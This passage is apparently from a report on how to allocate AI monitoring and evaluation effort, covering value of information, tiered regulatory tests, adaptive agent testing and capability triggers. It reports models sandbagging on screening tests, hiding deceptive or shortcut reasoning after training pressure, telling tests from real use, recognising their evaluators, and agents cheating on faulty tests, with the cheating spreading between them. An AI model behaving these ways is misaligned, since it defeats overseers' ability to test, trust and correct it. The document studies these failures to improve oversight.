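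The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because four of the five rules count many of the same scenarios. Those four all require a capability to be at least moderately effective, then add different conditions. The rule that required decisive effectiveness gave a clearly different ranking. Under it, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32 percent, the highest share of any capability. McPhail and colleagues would expect this pattern, since measures that share most of their components tend to agree.

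The pilot was also very small. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They say the particular ranking is tentative. A monitoring team could still copy the design with little effort by listing its tests, rating each one against a deliberately varied set of failures, and checking which tests stay near the top when the ranking rule changes. The team would learn much from agreement between rules only if they measured quite different things, such as largest regret and average loss averted.

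## How should monitoring change as evidence arrives?

Each decision rule compared so far gives one split of the budget, based on what the team knows at the start of the year. But a team can run a small test in January and move people in March. In the two-failure example, the rules disagree because nobody knows whether *p* is above 0.012. A team that found out would know which failure to watch without choosing a rule, so part of the budget could go to testing this.

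### What a study is worth

The *value of information* is how much a decision's expected outcome improves when people learn something before making it. Suppose *p* is either 0.001 or 0.05, with equal odds. If the team has to choose now, it should watch the speculative failure, which averts either 0.5 or 25, for an average of 12.75. If it learns *p* first, it will watch the familiar failure when *p* is 0.001, averting 6, and the speculative one when *p* is 0.05, averting 25. That averages 15.5, so learning *p* is worth 2.75.

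The money for the study has to come from the same budget. If the study uses a share *c*, the informed team averts 15.5(1 − *c*). This is more than 12.75 as long as *c* is below 2.75/15.5, so a study that settles *p* is worth up to about 18 percent of the budget.

No real study of a speculative failure would determine *p* with certainty, and a study's value falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. This table assumes that the study is equally accurate whichever value of *p* is correct.

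| Chance that the study is right | Loss averted if the study is free | Most that the study is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.5 | 18% of the budget |
| 90% | 14.3 | 11% |
| 80% | 13.05 | 2% |
| 77% or less | 12.75 | Nothing |

In the last row, the team would keep watching the speculative failure even after a reassuring result, because it would still consider a *p* of 0.05 too high to ignore. The study therefore has no value for this decision, since it can't change what the team does.

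To do this calculation, the team needs probabilities, but it wants the study because it doesn't have them. A perfect study would be worth only 2 percent of the budget if there is a 90 percent chance that *p* is 0.05, but 41 percent if that chance is 22 percent.

A team using minimax regret can judge a study without assigning odds, by asking how much it reduces the team's largest regret. Without a study, the best split has a largest regret of 4.27. After a study that settles *p*, the team picks the right target, and its only regret, at most 25*c*, comes from the effort spent on the study. The study therefore reduces the largest regret if *c* is below 17 percent. (The closeness to 18 percent is a coincidence.) The answer still depends on the bounds, and strangely, a team that becomes less sure about *p* would spend less to learn it. If the team raises the top of its range to 0.10, the study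 is worth at most 10 percent of the budget, because diverting effort from the speculative failure could now lose twice as much.

The value of a study also depends on how long its answer stays true. With equal odds, if *p* stayed the same for three years, the team could sensibly spend half of one year's budget on a perfect study. Three years seems optimistic for AI, since developers replace their models within months and forecasters have changed their minds just as fast.

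### Which tests a regulator should require

When a regulator orders a test, the company pays for it and may not want it, so the regulator has to justify the test. EU law requires such measures to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) explains what this requirement means for tests of AI models, drawing on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office.

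An evaluation first has to be suitable, meaning that it reaches some minimum level of effectiveness. Mougan and colleagues measure effectiveness by informational value, or how much the test reveals about the risk. They look for tests that resemble real conditions, relate closely to the risk, follow good measurement practice, and detect meaningful differences between models. A test that every model passes or every model fails reveals little.

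The evaluation also has to be necessary. It fails this requirement if another evaluation is at least as effective and less of a burden, counting money, computing power, staff time and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model. This is much the same as rejecting a dominated option, and it has the same weakness. Mougan and colleagues try it on three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

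- HonestCyberEval shows the model the piece of code that contains the flaw. It is cheap, and a model that fails even with this help is probably not dangerous, but success is only a weak sign of danger.
- BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up.
- CyberGym covers more flaws of more kinds and appears to cost the most.

The requirement doesn't eliminate any of the three methods, because each is effective to a degree that the other two can't match with less burden. The regulator then has to weigh the information each method provides against the burden it imposes.

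Mougan and colleagues say nobody yet has a good way to do this. A test may be more informative about one part of a risk than another, and its results can change with the sample or set-up. They recommend using several measures of informational value instead of a single score, and making a value judgement where the evidence is insufficient.

The value of information would give a common scale for comparing tests by how much they improve decisions. In the two-failure example, a study that is right 75 percent of the time is then no better than one that is right 60 percent of the time, because neither changes the choice. But to calculate it, a regulator would need odds for the risk and a list of the responses open to the company, and the company could dispute both. A regulator can probably do no more than ask what action each result would lead to, and drop tests for which nobody has an answer.

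Mougan and colleagues suggest testing in tiers. Evaluators start with cheap tests and move to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive, or if the test has become too easy for the models. They stop once they are confident enough in the estimate. As an invented example, if a full test costs 10 times as much as a screening test and 20 percent of models need both, the average cost per model is 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 3 times the cost of screening.

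Giving the full test only to models that pass a screening test saves resources, but it relies on models not deliberately underperforming on the screening. A model that did so would never get the full test, and OpenAI's sandbagging experiments showed that GPT-6 Astra can underperform when told to. Evaluators could guard against this by also giving the full test to a random sample of the models that fail the screening.

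### Letting results choose the next test

Within a single evaluation, a computer can reallocate effort after every trial. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried this on AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Agents' behavior varies between runs, so testers have to repeat each task, but repeating every task the same number of times wastes trials on tasks that never go wrong.

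Their method is a version of *Thompson sampling*, an old technique for choosing among options while learning about them. It works like this:

1. For each task, the computer keeps a probability distribution over how often the agent fails. The distribution starts out wide and narrows as results come in.
2. It draws one possible failure rate at random from each distribution and multiplies it by a score for how bad a failure would be.
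3. It runs the task with the highest product, records whether the agent failed, and updates that task's distribution.

A task with few trials has a wide distribution, so the failure rate drawn for it is sometimes high, and the task gets another trial. The computer also predicts failure rates from 17 features of the tasks, such as whether a task involves a payment, which provides rough estimates for tasks that haven't been tried. The impact score is 5 if the task calls for an irreversible action, 4 if the agent changes a record and has to take a payment or get confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only looks something up.

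Maji and Ghose Chowdhury took 824 recorded trials of an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and replayed them 30 times in different orders. The trials covered 70 airline tasks, such as changing a flight, from a benchmark called τ-bench. Each rule received a trial's result only after selecting that task. The table weights each failure by its impact score and compares the rules with an "oracle" that has every result in advance.

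| Rule for choosing the next trial | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task equally often | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, or 6 percent of the total, the full method found 86 percent of what the oracle found. A simpler method, which multiplies the observed failure rate by impact and chooses one trial in ten at random, found 82 percent.

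These results probably overstate how well the method would work for rare catastrophes. The agent failed in more than 40 percent of the evenly spread trials, so the computer soon had enough data to direct the search. If a failure happens once in 1,000 trials, 50 trials of that task have only a 5 percent chance of producing it. The highest impact score is only 5 times the lowest, while one loss in the monitoring example is 50 times the other. The tenth failure on the same task also counts as much as the first, although a developer learns much less from it. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't mean finding more kinds of failure.

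They also warn that a task with few trials should be considered unexamined rather than verified as safe. An agent that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6 percent chance of passing ten trials in a row. A monitoring team using a method like this would need to publish the number of trials beside each result, or readers would mistake a short list of failures for evidence of safety.

*Optimal stopping*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces a tool that avoids wasted trials by ending a test once the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has settled. In AISI's experiments on public benchmarks, the tool cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 percent without affecting the scores. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, because a rare success may be what the testers are looking for.

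A precise estimate can still be too low if the testers give the model too little computing power. AISI has found that testing with fixed limits on computing power can systematically underestimate what newer agents can do. So if a team stops its runs early, the best use of the computing power it saves may be fewer, much longer attempts.

### Triggers set in advance

Adaptive testing handles decisions that a computer can make every few minutes, but decisions about staff, safeguards and releases take months, and people have to prepare for them. Water planners prepare for their decisions with *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a method that Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) applied to the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands.

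Planners using the method work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, then map the sequences of measures that could follow, rather than picking one plan for the century. They begin with actions that are useful now, including hedges against things that may never happen, and try to keep later options open. They also choose *signposts*, which are things to watch, and *triggers*, the values at which they will change course.

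A trigger has to come well before the point of failure. Suppose a coastal town can tolerate a road flooding five times in a decade and needs ten years to raise it. If the town waits for the fifth flood, it will have a decade of worse flooding before the raised road opens. So its planners look for a lower flood frequency that would usually give ten years' warning, and perhaps a still lower one as a signal to start preparing. A lower trigger gives more time but also more false alarms, since a few bad winters can happen by chance.

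The same reasoning works for AI if a capability grows at a steady rate. Let *H* be the level at which a developer needs new safeguards, *L* the months it takes to build them, *τ* the months between tests, and *D* the months in which the capability doubles. The trigger should be no higher than

$$H \times 2^{-(L+\tau)/D}$$

AISI measures cyber capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model can complete by itself with a given reliability. Suppose a developer needs new safeguards in place when models reach a 40-hour horizon, takes six months to build them, and tests every three months. The horizon that triggers building should be set nine months of growth below 40 hours, because a model could pass it just after a test. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon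 was doubling every 8 months, which puts the trigger at about 18 hours. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, which lowers the trigger to about 11 hours.

If a developer kept the 18-hour trigger while capability doubled every 4.7 months, its models would reach 40 hours only 5.3 months after passing the trigger. If they passed it just after a test and the next test was three months later, the developer would have 2.3 months left for work that takes six. Even the 4.7-month estimate was too slow, since later models beat the projections. The growth rate therefore needs its own signpost, and a developer should recalculate its triggers whenever the rate changes.

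A trigger can also move the monitoring budget, but it should be an observation that would change the plan. A team that thinks the speculative failure's probability is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.05 is already monitoring that failure. It should move its budget to the familiar failure only if it sees evidence that is at least 3.5 times as likely if the probability is 0.001 as if it is 0.05. Weaker evidence may be worth recording but doesn't need a trigger.

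Someone also has to watch the signposts. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* examines who should monitor what, when and for whom. These questions are easy to leave open when everyone agrees that monitoring is a good idea. In AI, a developer usually sees the warning first, but the people who have to respond may work for a government, a cloud provider or a hospital.

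Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits AI companies with clear internal triggers but argues that each covers a single kind of hazard. Company policies have no explicit trigger or response for cases such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures, or a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself further. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies would file what they would do in given scenarios, and when. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

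The bond matters because companies can easily move triggers that become inconvenient. Mengesha points out that companies dislike fixed triggers for this reason, and that a badly set trigger can either raise false alarms, which wear out people's patience, or miss real problems, which lets harm build up. Filing plans would let outsiders notice when a company quietly changes one, but it wouldn't stop a company from filing a vague plan.

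### How quickly a trigger can pass

AISI's 2026 cyber tests are a good reason not to rely on a trigger to give much warning. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the attack's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed them all in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI said it would need harder tests with real defences.

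AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, one of its cyber ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, describes it as a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

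The results show that a test can go from too hard to too easy before anyone has used it to track progress. They don't establish what a member of the public could do with Astra, because AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, a configuration error made the test somewhat easier than intended, and a real company might have staff trying to stop the attack.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so a developer that had set its trigger at success in half of the runs would have had no warning before the next model it tested succeeded every time. The earlier test would have given some warning, because AISI counted completed steps as well as finished attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 of the 32 steps without ever finishing, and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

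A developer can also get an earlier trigger by acting when it cannot rule out a dangerous level of capability, as OpenAI did with Astra. This will restrict some harmless models too, but that seems reasonable when a capability can go from never appearing in one model to always appearing in the next.

### Tests that stop being informative

A developer that trains a model on the results of its monitoring may change what the monitoring can detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes an example. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who monitored only the open discussion would have concluded that the problem was getting better.

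Google's accident fits an earlier result. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which OpenAI penalised its o3 model for deceptive reasoning, and the model learned to hide the signs while continuing the behaviour. A team that wants to keep learning from a signal should therefore not use it in training. If the team has to train against one signal, it needs another that it has never trained against.

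Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Kovařík and colleagues use a hypothetical coding assistant to show how much this matters. The developer thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned and would plant security flaws in its code. The developer runs 1,000 tests and will use the assistant 10,000 times if it passes them all.

| How a misaligned assistant behaves | Its chance of passing | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned |
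|---|---|---|
| Plants a flaw 1% of the time, in tests and in use | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| Can't tell tests from use, and plants flaws as often as pays off | 37% | 27% |
| Can always tell tests from use | 100% | 50% |

In the middle row, the assistant's best plan is to plant a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks, or about ten times in use. The tests don't catch it reliably, but they force it to behave well most of the time. In the bottom row, the tests have no value, however many are run. Even an assistant that only sometimes sees proof that it is in real use may be able to behave perfectly until that proof appears.

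This would poorly describe many current failures, which are plain mistakes that appear as often in tests as in use. Success on a capability test also remains informative, because a model can pretend to be weaker than it is but not stronger. This objection therefore doesn't affect the Zero Energy results, though it could slightly affect Sol's failures.

For the other cases, making tests more realistic helps more than adding more of them, but it is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who its human operator was, despite initial countermeasures. A monitoring team could spend part of its budget measuring how often a model recognises a test, since a high rate would make all its other tests less useful.

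### Failures that are not on the list

Some failures don't appear when testers examine one model at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test. An agent could report the fault, submit correct code that failed the test, or cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's submitted work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see.

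Vaid traced that increase to a single sentence, given only to the teams, stating that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. When single agents got the same sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. A single-agent test could have found this part of the problem, but only with the right wording.

A developer that tested its agents separately would have recorded a low rate of cheating, with no sign that it could spread between them. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also involved many agents.

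To look for failures like this, a team could keep a reserve, which is part of the budget not assigned to any listed failure. It could use the reserve to let agents work together and watch what happens, follow up odd reports from users, or read a random sample of transcripts.

Nobody knows how likely such a search is to find something, but the team can calculate how likely a discovery must be to justify the search. Suppose the team sets aside a tenth of its budget and would otherwise avert 12.75. The reserve then reduces the amount averted by 1.275. Suppose also that the search might turn up, early in the year, a failure for which the full budget would avert 40. Moving the remaining nine tenths to that failure would gain 0.9 × (40 − 12.75), or about 24.5. The reserve is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a discovery is above 1.275/24.5, or about 5 percent. After a year in which testers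 were surprised this often, that seems a low threshold, though the 40 is an assumption, like the other numbers in the example.

The team can also use the reserve to correct mistakes about listed failures it has ranked too low to study. The simpler rules that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tried deal with such mistakes by choosing one trial in ten at random. Similarly, a monitoring team could pick one or two of the thirty-two failure modes it has no room for at random each year and study them properly.

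Part of the reserve should stay uncommitted until a trigger fires. If every specialist already has a full year of work, the team will have to cancel something before it can respond, and agreeing on what to cancel may take weeks.
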